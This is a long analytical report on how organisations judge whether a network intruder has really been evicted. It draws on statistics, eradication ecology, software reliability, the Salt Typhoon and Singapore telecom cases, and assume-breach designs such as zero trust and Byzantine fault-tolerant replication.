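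Under the rule of three, if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, 3/*n* is an approximate upper limit on its rate, at 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, and say it holds for more than 30 patients. If hunters find all 30 test footholds, the exact limit on their miss rate is 9.5%, close enough to the rule's 10%. To bring the limit down to 1%, they would need to find all of about 300.

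At a miss rate of 10%, the worst that is reasonably compatible with the test, the detection probability is 0.9 and the example company has a 4% chance that a foothold survived. The formula for someone with no prior opinion gives an expected miss rate of 1 in 32, which lowers that chance to 1.3%.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues against using cautious upper limits in further calculations because this can lead to bad decisions, and says it is "better to be candid than conservative". *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits makes the result more pessimistic than any of them alone. Both are right about the arithmetic, and a company comparing costs should use its best estimate. But that estimate depends on how the company represents its ignorance, so the company should show its managers the upper limit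 too.

The choice of test footholds matters more than the choice of formula. If the tester plants 30 copies of the same implant, the company learns how well it finds that implant. If the tester plants ten implants, ten false accounts and ten altered mail settings, the company learns about all three kinds, but less about each, because finding all ten of one kind is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 26% for that kind. A tester can also plant only the kinds of foothold they can think of, and the intruder may have used another.

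A test result also goes out of date. Security teams add exclusions to their detection rules so that the software ignores activity that has caused false alarms, but an exclusion may also hide an intruder who behaves the same way. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) tracked how long exclusions lasted in collections of detection rules. Of 71 exclusions on rules that were the only ones covering an attack technique, 63 (89%) were still in place at the end, compared with 1,093 of 1,268 (86%) on rules with some backup. The two groups persisted at about the same rate, so teams were apparently no quicker to review the exclusions that could do the most harm. A company that ran its 30 tests in January and has added exclusions every week since should not rely on the result in December.

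### When to stop looking

An organisation could always watch for longer. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. Nobody can therefore refute a claim that a precaution is necessary. If an analyst says in June that the company must keep watching because the intruder may still return, a quiet July will not prove the analyst wrong. The company therefore needs a reason to stop watching that doesn't depend on being certain the intruder is gone.

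Eradication programmes often declare success after a fixed period without a detection. Ramsey and colleagues report that two years is a popular rule for animal pests and that three to five years is common for weeds. Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal eradication*, reject both fixed periods and arbitrary confidence levels. They call certainty that a species is gone "fanciful", because surveys miss some plants, and seeds can survive in the soil. They recommend stopping when the expected cost of more surveys exceeds the expected benefit, which is avoiding the damage the plant would do if it escaped after surveys stopped.

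The example company could use this rule month by month. Suppose close monitoring costs $50,000 a month and finding a surviving foothold would save $2 million. Using the same waiting model as before, the calculation is:

| Silence so far | Chance that the next 30 days reveal a foothold | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 4.1% | $81,000 |
| 90 days | 3.3% | $66,000 |
| 120 days | 2.6% | $53,000 |
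| 150 days | 2.1% | $42,000 |

The company should stop close monitoring after 150 days, when there is still a 13% chance that a foothold survived. If finding it would instead save $20 million, the company should continue for about 14 months, which would lower the chance to 5%. A dental practice and a defence ministry could therefore follow the same rule and stop at very different times.

The rule's results depend heavily on how one estimates what remains. Regan and colleagues applied it to bitterweed and concluded that managers should declare the plant eradicated after three years of empty surveys. Rout and McCarthy (2008), in *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species*, applied similar economic reasoning to the same plant but estimated the chance of its presence from past sightings, and got 11 years. *Robust decisions for declaring eradication of invasive species*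 criticises both approaches for leaving out uncertainty.

The harm from being wrong is also hard to estimate. Ramsey and colleagues note that it can include lost reputation and biodiversity, and that many managers simply try to avoid a false declaration. A company can estimate what it would pay to repeat an eviction, but may struggle to put a price on the theft of its customers' medical records.

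An intruder who hides deliberately poses a more serious problem. Suppose a surviving intruder acts only once every 300 days. The first month of monitoring would then have less than a 1% chance of revealing them, and an expected saving of about $13,000. Under the rule, the company would not monitor at all, even though there was still a 30% chance that a foothold had survived. Monitoring would indeed be a poor use of the money, but the company could easily mistake the decision not to monitor for evidence that the network was clean. It should spend the $50,000 on rebuilding servers instead.

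Ecologists can also expect survivors to become easier to find. The models that Ramsey and colleagues review for areas under continued low-intensity surveillance assume that an undetected population grows and spreads, so even a weak survey will probably find it eventually. A network intruder may not become easier to find, because someone with one good foothold may prefer not to create more.

Some of the ecologists' practical advice applies better to networks. Individual animals may avoid traps, so Ramsey and colleagues suggest also using methods that don't need the animal to interact with a device, such as cameras or tests for traces of DNA. Canary credentials likewise miss an intruder who avoids them, but examining a server's disk can still find traces of that intruder.

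### Failure-free running

Engineers who certify aircraft software face a more extreme version of the problem. The software may be required to average less than one failure in a billion hours, and they want to know whether a long test without failures is good enough evidence that it meets that requirement.

Littlewood and Strigini show that a failure-free test of software can establish little on its own. They assume that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate and that the observer begins with no opinion about it. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), which is 50% when the two periods are equal. Engineers would therefore have to watch the software run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure before it had an even chance of running for another billion.

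On the same assumptions, 90 days without an alarm would give the company only an even chance of another 90. The company can usually be more confident than that, because it has some other evidence. The software calculation assumes that every program will eventually fail, whereas an eviction may have removed every foothold, leaving nothing to cause an alarm. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that they would now pay more attention to the "probability of perfection", the chance that a program contains no faults. For an eviction, the equivalent is 1 − *q*.

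Littlewood and Strigini's general finding still applies despite that difference. Someone who needs very high confidence but can run only a short test must have been nearly that confident before the test. A company that wants to be 99.9% sure after a quiet month needs to get most of its assurance from how it evicted the intruders.

Their work on debugging also helps explain why later checks find less. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so engineers fix those and the rare ones remain. In one program, reaching a certain average time between failures took 22 times that average in testing. By the time the average had risen to between three and four times its earlier value, total testing time was 70 times the new average. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Hunters likewise tend to remove noisy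 footholds first, so the footholds left for a third hunt are quieter than those present at the first.

These calculations require the test to resemble later use. Engineers can choose test inputs that match those the software will encounter in flight, but a network intruder may behave differently once the watch ends. An intruder who expects the company to stop watching after 90 days can stay quiet until day 91, in which case the silence would not be evidence of what comes next.

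### Models that track whether an intruder remains

Several recent papers account for this kind of uncertainty by modeling automated response as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the responder must choose actions without seeing the true state of the system. The responder starts with a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities after each observation and uses them to choose the next action.

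*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) uses a language model to plan the response and accounts for uncertainty about whether responders have correctly identified, contained and removed the attack. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) tracks the chance that each part of a network is safe and, separately, the chance that responders have finished each of six stages there, including eviction. This would suit the example company, because its managers could see that work on the laptops was probably finished while the directory server was still in doubt.

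The updates still need something equivalent to *D*. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) uses a table of how likely each observation is in each state of the network. A digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, can help fill in such a table because researchers know exactly what is in the simulation. But the twin contains only the kinds of foothold that its builders included.

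No published study appears to have compared such estimates with the footholds later found in real networks after an eviction. Until one does, a figure such as "eviction 97% complete" is only a model's output, and managers should ask what assumptions about quiet intruders were built into the model.

### An intruder who adapts to the checks

The main objection to these calculations is that *D* depends on the intruder's behavior as well as on the checks, and an intruder who learns what the checks are can change that behavior. A test with 30 planted footholds measures how well hunters find footholds that a colleague chose, but a capable intruder will choose ones they expect the hunters to miss. They may even learn what the checks are by reading the security team's email.

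Littlewood and Strigini describe engineering colleagues they respect who make a broader objection, that demanding probabilities for design faults is "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion". The same danger exists here, because a manager who hears "8%" may not remember that it came from two guesses.

The objection is right that no single value of *D* covers every intruder. But responders can still estimate it for a stated kind of intruder, by saying what that intruder would have to do. A criminal who wants a ransom has to encrypt or steal files before long. A spy who wants the finance director's new mail has to collect it somehow. The company could present its 90 days of silence like this, again with *q* at 0.3:

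| Kind of intruder | Assumed detection probability | Chance that a foothold survived |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal who needs to act within weeks | 95% | 2% |
| Spy who acts about once a month | 47% | 18% |
| Spy whose implant stays dormant throughout | 0% | 30% |

This is much more useful than an average of the three rows. But each row is only as reliable as its assumption, and responders may be wrong about which kind of intruder they face.

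Another reply is to plan for the worst case. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) models an attacker who knows the true state of a machine and sees everything the defender sees, while the defender sees only the number of alerts. A plan that works against such an attacker doesn't rely on secrecy. For the example company, the simplest worst case is a detection probability of zero. Silence is then no evidence that the intruder has gone, and only a more thorough eviction can reduce the risk. If rebuilding the remaining servers cut *q* from 0.3 to 0.05, the company would benefit however well the intruder hid.

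But worst-case planning has no natural end, because someone can always imagine an implant in a layer that nobody has replaced. A company that acted on every such possibility would never reconnect. It makes most sense to use the worst case to decide which systems to rebuild, and a more realistic estimate to decide when to reopen.

Monitoring may also protect the company without revealing an intruder, by forcing the intruder to stay mostly inactive. If defenders have an independent 0.25 chance of catching each action, an intruder who wants better than even odds of remaining hidden can take at most two actions during the entire watch. That limit makes it hard to explore a network or steal much from it.

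This is a good argument for monitoring, but it doesn't make the network any cleaner. Monitoring also offers little protection against an intruder who needs to act only once, for example to wipe the backups, or who can wait. Responders can make waiting less attractive by not announcing when the close watch will end and by running some later hunts at unpredictable times, so an intruder can't choose a date after which it is safe to act.

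## How have public declarations of eviction held up?

Victims seldom publish how an eviction turned out, but some have announced that an intruder is gone or made a similar claim. Several American telephone companies did so after the Salt Typhoon intrusions.

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for an espionage group that American officials link to the Chinese government. In 2024 investigators found that the group had broken into telephone companies and taken records of who called whom, when and where. It also obtained the calls and texts of a smaller number of people, mostly in government or politics. China denies involvement.

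### What companies and officials said in 2024

Insurance Journal (2024), citing unnamed people, reported on 20 November that T-Mobile was "highly confident" that the intruders' method of access was gone. A week later the company's chief security officer, Simon (2024), wrote in *An Update on Recent Cyberattacks Targeting the US Wireless Companies* that "we do not see these or other attackers in our systems at this time". He said the attackers had come through another provider's network, and that T-Mobile had cut its connection to that network. He declined to promise anything "with absolute certainty".

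T-Mobile held the other provider to a harder test. A spokesperson said in The Record's *T-Mobile rebuffed breach attempts by hackers likely connected to China’s Salt Typhoon* that the company would not reconnect until it had "a high level of confidence" in that provider's network, which presumably required more than seeing no attackers there.

At a federal briefing in early December, Jeff Greene of CISA told reporters, "We cannot say with certainty that the adversary has been evicted", according to Cybersecurity Dive. He said this was because investigators still did not know the scope of what the intruders were doing. Officials added that no compromised network had yet removed the group. They also said it was impossible to predict when the intruders would be fully out, according to The Record's *FBI, CISA say Chinese hackers are still lurking in US telecom systems*.

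On 27 December Anne Neuberger, a White House security adviser, said officials would feel more confident that the intruders were out, and would stay out, once companies had made their networks defensible. She added that the group erased logs and that many companies had not kept adequate ones.

AT&T announced the next day, "We detect no activity by nation-state actors in our networks at this time." Verizon said at about the same time that it had "contained" the incident and had seen no intruder activity "for some time". It added that an unnamed independent security firm had confirmed the containment.

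| Date | Speaker | Claim | How it compares with the three statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 November | T-Mobile | Sees no attackers and has cut one connection | No activity is seen, and one known route is closed |
| Early December | CISA | Cannot say with certainty that the intruders are out | Declines to say that no foothold remains |
| 27 December | White House | Would be more confident once networks are defensible | Declines to say that no foothold remains, and asks about future break-ins too |
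| 28 December | AT&T | Detects no activity | No activity is seen |
| Late December | Verizon | Has seen no activity for some time and has contained the incident | No activity is seen, and perhaps the known footholds are removed |

"Contained" is hard to classify. In CISA's playbooks, responders contain an intruder before removing them, so a company could truthfully report containment while footholds remained. Verizon may have meant more, but by its account the outside firm confirmed only containment.

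Neither company said that no foothold remained, but the news coverage could easily give that impression. Fortune's headline was *AT&T says its network is now clear after Salt Typhoon hack* (2024), and Cybersecurity Dive wrote that both companies "said they evicted" the group. "Clear" and "evicted" are the journalists' words, and both are stronger than the ones AT&T used.

This explains much of the apparent disagreement between the companies and the government. Greene was talking about whether the intruders were gone, while AT&T was describing what it could see, so both could be right about the same network on the same day.

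Verizon's "for some time" may conflict with what the officials said, but outsiders cannot tell, because Verizon gave no dates and the officials named no victims. If the period reached back to early December, Verizon was seeing no intruders while officials believed that every compromised network still had them. In that case, either the officials were wrong about Verizon or its monitoring was missing something.

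### The doubts that followed

CyberScoop's 2025 article *A house full of open windows* reports that American officials kept insisting that the group was active in US networks. Experts told the outlet that the companies' statements were full of legalese and described a single point in time.

They also had technical reasons for doubt. Searching even one telephone company properly would probably require examining tens of thousands of machines. Silas Cutler, a researcher at the security firm Censys, said he had too few specific indicators of compromise to hunt for the group reliably.

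Other doubts were about whether the intruders would come back. Censys counted more than 200,000 internet-facing devices of four types that the group had reportedly targeted, though it acknowledged that not all were vulnerable. The number had fallen by only 25% over six months. The count is a fair reason to expect more break-ins, but it is not evidence that the first intruders had stayed.

Nobody appears to have publicly refuted either company's statement since, but no outsider has been able to confirm one. On 12 June 2025 Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked both chief executives for documents on the remaining vulnerabilities. According to the committee, both companies confirmed that Mandiant had carried out relevant assessments but refused to hand them over. Nextgov's *Senator says AT&T and Verizon blocked release of Salt Typhoon security reports*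 (2026) reports that Cantwell then asked Mandiant, which declined after direction from both companies.

On 3 February 2026, Cantwell asked Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, to call the chief executives of AT&T and Verizon to a hearing (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*, 2026). Cruz's spokesperson replied that the committee had already discussed the subject in December (Broadband Breakfast, *Cantwell Says AT&T, Verizon Blocked Salt Typhoon Inquiry*, 2026).

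Cantwell argues that the companies are "either unwilling or unable" to show that their networks are secure. The refusal to share the reports is weak evidence that intruders remain, because a report on a network's defences would help the next attacker, and a company's lawyers might want to withhold even a favourable one. But the companies cited the reports to support their claims, so it is reasonable to expect them to let someone check. They could show the committee in confidence which systems Mandiant examined, over what dates and with which logs.

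Cantwell wants proof that the networks are "now secure from this attack". AT&T's December 2024 announcement claimed much less than that, so AT&T could prove all of it and still not satisfy her.

Neuberger's condition for confidence was that the companies make their networks defensible, but no federal rule now requires them to do so. After the intrusions, the Federal Communications Commission created a legal duty for telephone companies to secure their networks. It rescinded the rule in late 2025 and relied on voluntary agreements instead.

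By August 2026, the FBI had counted at least 200 victim companies in 80 countries and described the threat as ongoing, according to *T-Mobile Cyber Team Physically Cuts Cable to Remove Chinese Hackers From Network* (Baran, 2026). The FBI's assessment covers the whole campaign, so it doesn't contradict a claim about one company's network unless officials say the intruders are in that network.

### How T-Mobile cut the cable

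That same month Bloomberg published a fuller account of the T-Mobile intrusion, which PhoneArena (2026) retells. In 2024, staff noticed suspicious traffic to a T-Mobile device near the company's headquarters in Bellevue, Washington. It seemed to come from a T-Mobile router in California, but that router was switched off when they checked it.

They traced the traffic to a router in Chicago that belonged to another provider. The intruders had disguised it as the Californian one so it could connect to the device near Bellevue. Simon and his colleagues drove to the data centre and cut the device's cable with scissors.

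The discovery resembles the one that exposed Fire Ant, because in both cases two pieces of evidence contradicted each other. A router without power cannot send traffic, even if traffic convincingly appears to come from it.

Cutting a cable also removes the need to trust the device's own software to report that the connection is off, as one must when switching it off remotely. T-Mobile could be certain that nothing was passing through that cable, but not about any other route. When the company later examined the device in isolation, it was too late to learn much about the intruders.

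Baran adds that T-Mobile's staff had hunted for months without success before they noticed the traffic. Simon wrote in 2024 that the attempts had begun only in the preceding weeks and that he saw no earlier ones. The staff may therefore have found nothing because there was nothing to find, although both they and Simon could have missed an earlier intruder.

Later accounts differ from the 2024 one on how far the attackers got. In 2024 Simon described "attempts to infiltrate our systems". PhoneArena writes that the attackers got into some routing equipment at the edge of the network, though not into the core or customer data. T-Mobile's own later account, *T‑Mobile presenta su transformación en ciberseguridad en un nuevo informe* (2026), describes attackers who came in through the other provider and posed as a trusted router at the network's edge.

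So the claim about customer data has held up, at least on T-Mobile's evidence. But many readers in 2024 would have taken "attempts" to mean the attackers never got in.

### Operation Cyber Guardian

Singapore's government chose its words more carefully after a similar attack. UNC3886, an espionage group that Mandiant suspects of links to China, broke into the networks of all four of Singapore's major telephone operators (M1, Simba, Singtel and StarHub). The operators detected the group and told the authorities, who launched a joint response in March 2025, according to The Star's *Singapore mounts largest cybersecurity op against UNC3886, more than 100 cyberdefenders activated* (2026).

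Singapore's government named the group in July 2025 but withheld the details. When it disclosed the operation on 9 February 2026, the work had lasted more than eleven months and involved over 100 defenders from six agencies. The official account is the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Largest Multi-Agency Cyber Operation Mounted to Counter Threat* (2026).

The agency, known as CSA, writes that the intruders got past one operator's firewall using a flaw that had no patch. They also used rootkits, programs that hide themselves and other malicious software, so defenders had to check the networks comprehensively. The intruders took a small amount of technical data and, in one instance, gained limited access to critical systems.

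CSA makes these claims about the outcome:

- Defenders have carried out remediation and "closed off UNC3886’s access points". This is a claim that the known footholds are removed, or at least the known ways in.
- They have expanded their monitoring, partly to catch new attempts by the group to re-enter.
- CSA has no evidence so far that the intruders reached customer records or disrupted services. How reassuring this is depends on the surviving logs, and these intruders were covering their tracks.
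- The response has "contributed to containing the attacks so far".

CSA does not claim that it has evicted the group, that no foothold remains, or even that defenders currently see no activity. One of its headings is "The fight is ongoing".

The minister responsible for cybersecurity was just as cautious that day. Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Operation CYBER GUARDIAN*, said that the operation had managed, "for now, to limit the attackers’ activities". She also warned that such groups would not easily give up trying "to regain a firmer foothold in our telco systems". Taken literally, "firmer" suggests that the group still had a weaker foothold, and nothing else she said rules that out, though this is probably reading too much into a speech.

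This restraint is impressive because the government had a motive to claim more. Teo said that businesses might avoid Singapore if they were unsure whether its systems were clean. The restraint also makes the announcement hard to prove wrong, since everything CSA published in February could still be true even if UNC3886 were found in one of the four networks tomorrow.

Other accounts are less careful. Computer Weekly's *Singapore mounts largest ever cyber operation to oust APT actor* (2026) describes a campaign to "purge" the group. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) has also varied its own wording. In February it wrote that the group had gained access to parts of the operators' networks. In a later summary of 2025, *CSA's Initiatives to Strengthen Singapore's Cyber Defences Amid an AI-Driven Threat Landscape*, it called the incident an "attempted cyber intrusion" and wrote that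 the operation "successfully contained the incident". Someone who read only that summary would think the group never got in.

### Intruders who came back

Response firms sometimes describe evictions that did not last, usually without naming the victim. In *Detection déjà vu*, Lambert and Donohue recount two investigations by the security firm Red Canary in the same network.

In the first case, the intruder had hidden scripts in the Windows registry, a database of settings, so they would keep running. There was a remote-control tool on a directory server, and the intruder was using a compromised web server to look for administrators. Red Canary's partner worked with the customer to remove the persistence mechanisms and clean up.

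Months later Red Canary returned, and its staff immediately recognised very similar activity. The same remote-control tool was on another directory server. This time the intruder used newer servers and unfamiliar malware, and had hidden code inside the Windows service that tidies up disks. Lambert and Donohue think the same intruder was probably responsible for both intrusions.

They don't establish how that intruder got back in. New servers and malware would fit a fresh break-in, but the intruder could also have used a surviving foothold to install new tools. The first investigation had found signs of administrator-level access, so the intruder may instead have used a stolen password that nobody reset.

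Secureworks' *Tales from the Trenches* describes intruders who returned after an eviction and tried to find out how the defenders had noticed them. The intruders copied one security product's folder, apparently to look for signs that it had detected them, and a week later collected files from another. Secureworks was using a third product, its own, to watch them.

Secureworks calls the return "re-entry" but does not explain how it happened either. Its account suggests that a group that has studied the defenders' tools will be harder to detect next time, so a detection probability measured before the first eviction may be too high for the second.

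Both accounts come from companies with a product to sell, and in both the company caught the intruder when the intruder came back. A security firm has much less reason to write about an intruder it missed twice.

### Was it a missed foothold or a fresh break-in?

A declaration that no foothold remained was wrong if an old one survived, but it may have been right if the intruder broke in again, although the victim is no better off. Responders also need to know which happened, because a missed foothold requires a wider search, while a new break-in requires finding and closing the way in.

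Suppose the example company reconnected its network on 1 March and finds the same intruder on 1 August. Its investigators could look for evidence like this:

| Finding | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A server was contacting the intruder's address in April | A missed foothold |
| The intruder is using an account created before the eviction that nobody removed | A missed foothold |
| The intruder is using a cloud key copied before the eviction | A missed foothold, because a working stolen key is one |
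| An employee opened a malicious email on 30 July, and all later activity spreads from that laptop | A fresh break-in |
| The intruder exploited the original, unrepaired flaw on 30 July, with no sign of activity before that | A fresh break-in, and a failure to repair the flaw |
| The intruder has new tools and new servers | Either |

The investigators need old logs for most of this. With only 90 days of logs, they would have no record of the server's connections in April.

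Investigators can prove that they missed a foothold by finding one that predates the eviction and still works, but no similar find would prove that the intruder had been fully evicted and then broke back in. The malicious email shows that the intruder came in on 30 July, but the intruder might also have had an implant elsewhere since the winter and sent the email to get a second way in.

Connections to other organisations also make it harder to declare a network clean. An intruder evicted from T-Mobile could have remained in the other provider's network and tried the same link again. A company should decide in advance whether its declaration covers connected networks it cannot search. T-Mobile avoided the problem by cutting the connection.

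### Why nobody can calculate a success rate

The share of declared evictions that succeed can't be calculated from the public cases, so managers can't use it as a starting estimate of their own chance of success.

Failed evictions are discovered late or not at all, and victims don't have to disclose every failure that is discovered. Suppose 100 companies declare that their intruder is gone, and 20 are wrong. If ten of those 20 eventually find out and four say so publicly, an outsider counting public failures would conclude that 96% of the evictions worked, when only 80% did.

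Now suppose 60 of the 100 companies are wrong, but only 12 find out and four of those say so. The outsider again counts four failures, although the true success rate is now 40% instead of 80%. Waiting another few years would help only if more companies discovered and disclosed their failures.

Successful evictions are also hard to count. Nobody has publicly refuted AT&T's December 2024 declaration, but that could also be true if the intruders had stayed unnoticed.

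The number of eviction attempts is also unknown. The FBI has counted 200 victims of Salt Typhoon, far more than the companies that have spoken publicly about it, and some of the others may have carried out evictions privately. The companies that do speak are unlikely to be typical, because a company that believes its eviction went well has more reason to announce it than one that is unsure.

The declarations differ in meaning, so no single test applies to all of them. AT&T's would be false only if the company had detected activity on 28 December 2024 and denied it. It would still be true if an intruder had stayed hidden that day or returned the next. A declaration that no foothold remained would be false if even one stolen key still worked.

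## How does an organisation operate if it assumes the intruder is still inside?

A company that closes an incident may be wrong that the intruder has gone, so it can run its network in a way that limits the harm a remaining intruder could do. This approach, called "assume breach", means designing and running a network as if an intruder were already inside. The assumption may be false for a particular network, and adopting it provides no evidence about whether a foothold remains.

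### From a speech to a design standard

The US National Security Agency (NSA) was early to state this idea publicly. On 16 December 2010 Debora Plunkett, head of its Information Assurance Directorate, told a security forum, "We have to build our systems on the assumption that adversaries will get in", eWeek reported. She expected the most sophisticated intruders to go unnoticed. Help Net Security's *NSA considers its networks compromised* lists standardisation, constant auditing and sensors as the agency's response.

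Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, wrote that the NSA's assumption was hardly a revelation, because good security had always allowed for breaches. Acting on that assumption was harder. A writer at the security site Securosis guessed that the strategy must be compartmentalisation and recovery, but found the details "mind-boggling".

Microsoft's *Red Teaming* (2014) uses the phrase for a way of testing, an "Assume Breach strategy" that relies on a red team. Microsoft has since described how this team attacks the company's live cloud systems while a separate team defends them. According to Shinder's *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper* (2016), the aim is to find gaps in detection and response. Testers can also make the breach a starting condition, which avoids arguments about whether an employee would have clicked on a malicious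 link. CISA did this at the water utility in 2026 when it gave its red team access to a machine.

The phrase also describes a way of running a network every day, and the best-known form of this is zero trust. *Zero Trust Architecture*, a NIST publication (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate decisions about each request for access "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Older designs put a strong barrier around the network and trusted whoever was inside, so an intruder who got past the barrier could move around freely.

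Rose and colleagues compare this to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint counts as trusted and can wander around the terminal. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each gate. The publication has seven tenets:

1. Every data source and computing service is a resource to protect.
2. The organisation secures all communication, and being on its own network earns a machine no trust.
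3. A user gets access to one resource for one session, with the fewest privileges that the task needs.
4. The decision depends on who is asking, the state of their device, and other facts such as the time or unusual behaviour.
5. The organisation monitors the state of all its devices.
6. It checks identity and permission before allowing access, and may check again during the session.
7. It collects as much information as it can about its devices and traffic, and uses it to improve the rules.

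Rose and colleagues call these an ideal and expect most organisations to run a mix of old and new designs. They also write that organisations can reduce uncertainty about access decisions but cannot eliminate it.

### What could a hidden intruder do?

Assuming breach replaces the question "Is anyone there?" with three others: what could a hidden intruder do, for how long, and would we notice? The example company can answer these without finding anyone. It could begin with an intruder who controls one ordinary laptop:

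| Question | Network as it was | Network after changes |
|---|---|---|
| What could they do? | Try to log in to the other 299 machines, and steal an administrator's password if one logs in to the laptop | Use the mail and files that the laptop's owner can use |
| For how long? | Until somebody finds the implant | Up to 30 days, if a monthly rebuild removes the implant and nothing restores it |
| Would we notice? | Probably not, because the laptop's logs stay on the laptop | Probably, if they try to connect to another laptop, which now raises an alarm |

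The first row depends on segmentation, dividing a network so that each machine can reach only the parts it needs. Segmentation would have blocked the route CISA's hunters found from an ordinary office account to industrial control equipment, even for an intruder with a stolen account.

Least privilege applies the same idea to accounts. A backup account needs to read files but not to create other accounts. If the company's systems enforced that limit, an intruder who took over the account could still steal a lot of data, but could not use the account to create others in the directory and keep access through them.

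Administrators need separate workstations because an intruder on an ordinary laptop can capture whatever somebody types there, including an administrator's password. Microsoft (2019) describes tightly controlled workstations on which staff both manage production systems and read email. Keeping email off these workstations would be safer, since intruders often get in through malicious messages, but administrators would then need a second computer.

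### A token that expires and a key that does not

Suppose the intruder copied the example company's cloud key unnoticed on 1 February, and the company carried out the eviction on 1 March. A static key doesn't expire, so the copy still opens the cloud tenant a year later unless somebody replaces the key.

Now suppose the company uses tokens that expire after 24 hours. The stolen copy is useless by 2 February, even though nobody knows about the theft. An intruder with an implant on the laptop can steal a new token each day throughout February, but once the responders remove the implant on 1 March, the last stolen token expires by 2 March. The responders have to stop the intruder from getting new tokens, but they don't need a list of the old ones.

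Expiry also makes it harder for an intruder to hide by staying inactive. A stolen static key can sit unused for months, but an intruder who relies on daily tokens has to steal a new one every day. If the company's monitoring has a 1% chance of detecting each theft, independent of the others, it has about a 60% chance of detecting at least one in 90 days.

Short-lived tokens achieve very little if the intruder has stolen a long-lived credential that can request new ones. Even without such a credential, an intruder can do serious damage in 24 hours. At 100 GB an hour, copying everything in a tenant that holds 400 GB takes four hours. Short-lived tokens therefore protect future mail much better than mail already stored.

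### Rebuilding machines that look healthy

Organisations can also rebuild every machine on a schedule, which can remove implants they have not detected. The example company could rebuild ten of its 300 machines a day, so that each one is rebuilt every 30 days. A rebuild ensures only that one disk is clean at that moment, provided the installation media are sound.

A restored machine can be compromised again from elsewhere in the network. *Highly Available Smart Grid Control Centers through Intrusion Tolerance* (2012) warns that an intruder may reuse the same flaw, so machines have to recover faster than intruders can compromise them.

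For example, if a company rebuilds each machine every 30 days and the intruder spreads to machines at random, each new implant lasts 15 days on average. If the intruder spreads from each compromised machine to another every 20 days, each implant leads to an average of 0.75 new ones, and the intrusion eventually dies out. But an intruder who knows the schedule will choose machines that the company has just rebuilt. Each implant then lasts about 30 days and leads to an average of 1.5 new ones, so the intrusion grows. Segmentation that halved the rate of spread would reduce this to 0.75. Scheduled rebuilding therefore works much better on a network that already restricts movement.

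Rebuilding also destroys evidence. MITRE's *Restoring Trust in the Enterprise* notes that virtual machines make it easier to remove an intruder's foothold, "albeit temporarily", but harder to analyse the malware afterwards. A company that erases ten machines a day should keep copies of at least some of the disks, or it may remove the same implant every month without learning how it gets in.

### A service that stays correct while compromised

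The most rigorous method of removing an intruder without detecting them comes from research on replicated services. Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002) describes a system in which several computers, called replicas, run the same service. The system gives correct answers even if some replicas send false ones, as an intruder might make them do.

To tolerate *f* faulty replicas, the service needs at least 3*f* + 1 replicas in total. The reasoning for a service that stores one value is as follows:

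1. Of *n* replicas, *f* may never respond, so the service can wait for only *n* − *f* of them when it saves a new value.
2. When someone later reads the value, the service again hears from only *n* − *f* replicas.
3. The two groups may have as few as *n* − 2*f* replicas in common.
4. Up to *f* of those may be lying, which leaves *n* − 3*f* honest replicas that know the new value.
5. At least one such replica must exist, so *n* must be greater than 3*f*.

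With four replicas, the service can tolerate one that an intruder controls, but an intruder with enough time could take over a second. Castro and Liskov therefore restart the replicas in turn, whether or not anyone suspects they are compromised. A timer that the intruder cannot alter starts a small program in read-only memory, which restarts the replica with verified code. The replica then gets new communication keys and replaces any corrupted data with correct copies from the others.

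The service can survive any number of break-ins over its lifetime, provided that fewer than a third of the replicas fail within one "window of vulnerability". This window lasts 2*T*ₖ + *T*ᵣ, where *T*ₖ is the longest time between key changes and *T*ᵣ is the longest time from a replica's failure to its recovery. If four replicas take turns recovering and each takes five minutes, each restarts every 20 minutes. An intruder who breaks into a replica just after it restarts has about 25 minutes before its next recovery finishes. Changing keys every 15 seconds adds half a minute to the window, and the intruder would have to control two replicas within it to corrupt the service. An attack that slows recoveries would lengthen the window, so Castro and Liskov suggest timing them and alerting an administrator if they take too long.

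This is a much stronger guarantee than a quiet watch period can provide, and it doesn't depend on detecting the intruder. But an ordinary company network does not meet its conditions:

- The replicas all do the same job, so the honest ones can outvote a liar. A finance laptop and a web server do different jobs and cannot check each other's answers.
- The replicas must fail independently. *System on Chip Rejuvenation in the Wake of Persistent Attacks* (2023) recommends using different operating systems or separately written programs so that they don't share flaws. Company laptops usually run the same software, and one stolen administrator's password may open all of them.
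- Each replica needs protected hardware for its keys, its timer and its recovery program. Many office devices have no such recovery system.
- The guarantee covers correct answers but not secrecy. A single compromised replica can leak everything it holds, which may be all that a spy wants.

A company could still use the design for one critical service, such as the system that decides who may log in. The design need not slow the service much. Castro and Liskov's replicated file system ran between 2% faster and 24% slower than ordinary systems without replicas.

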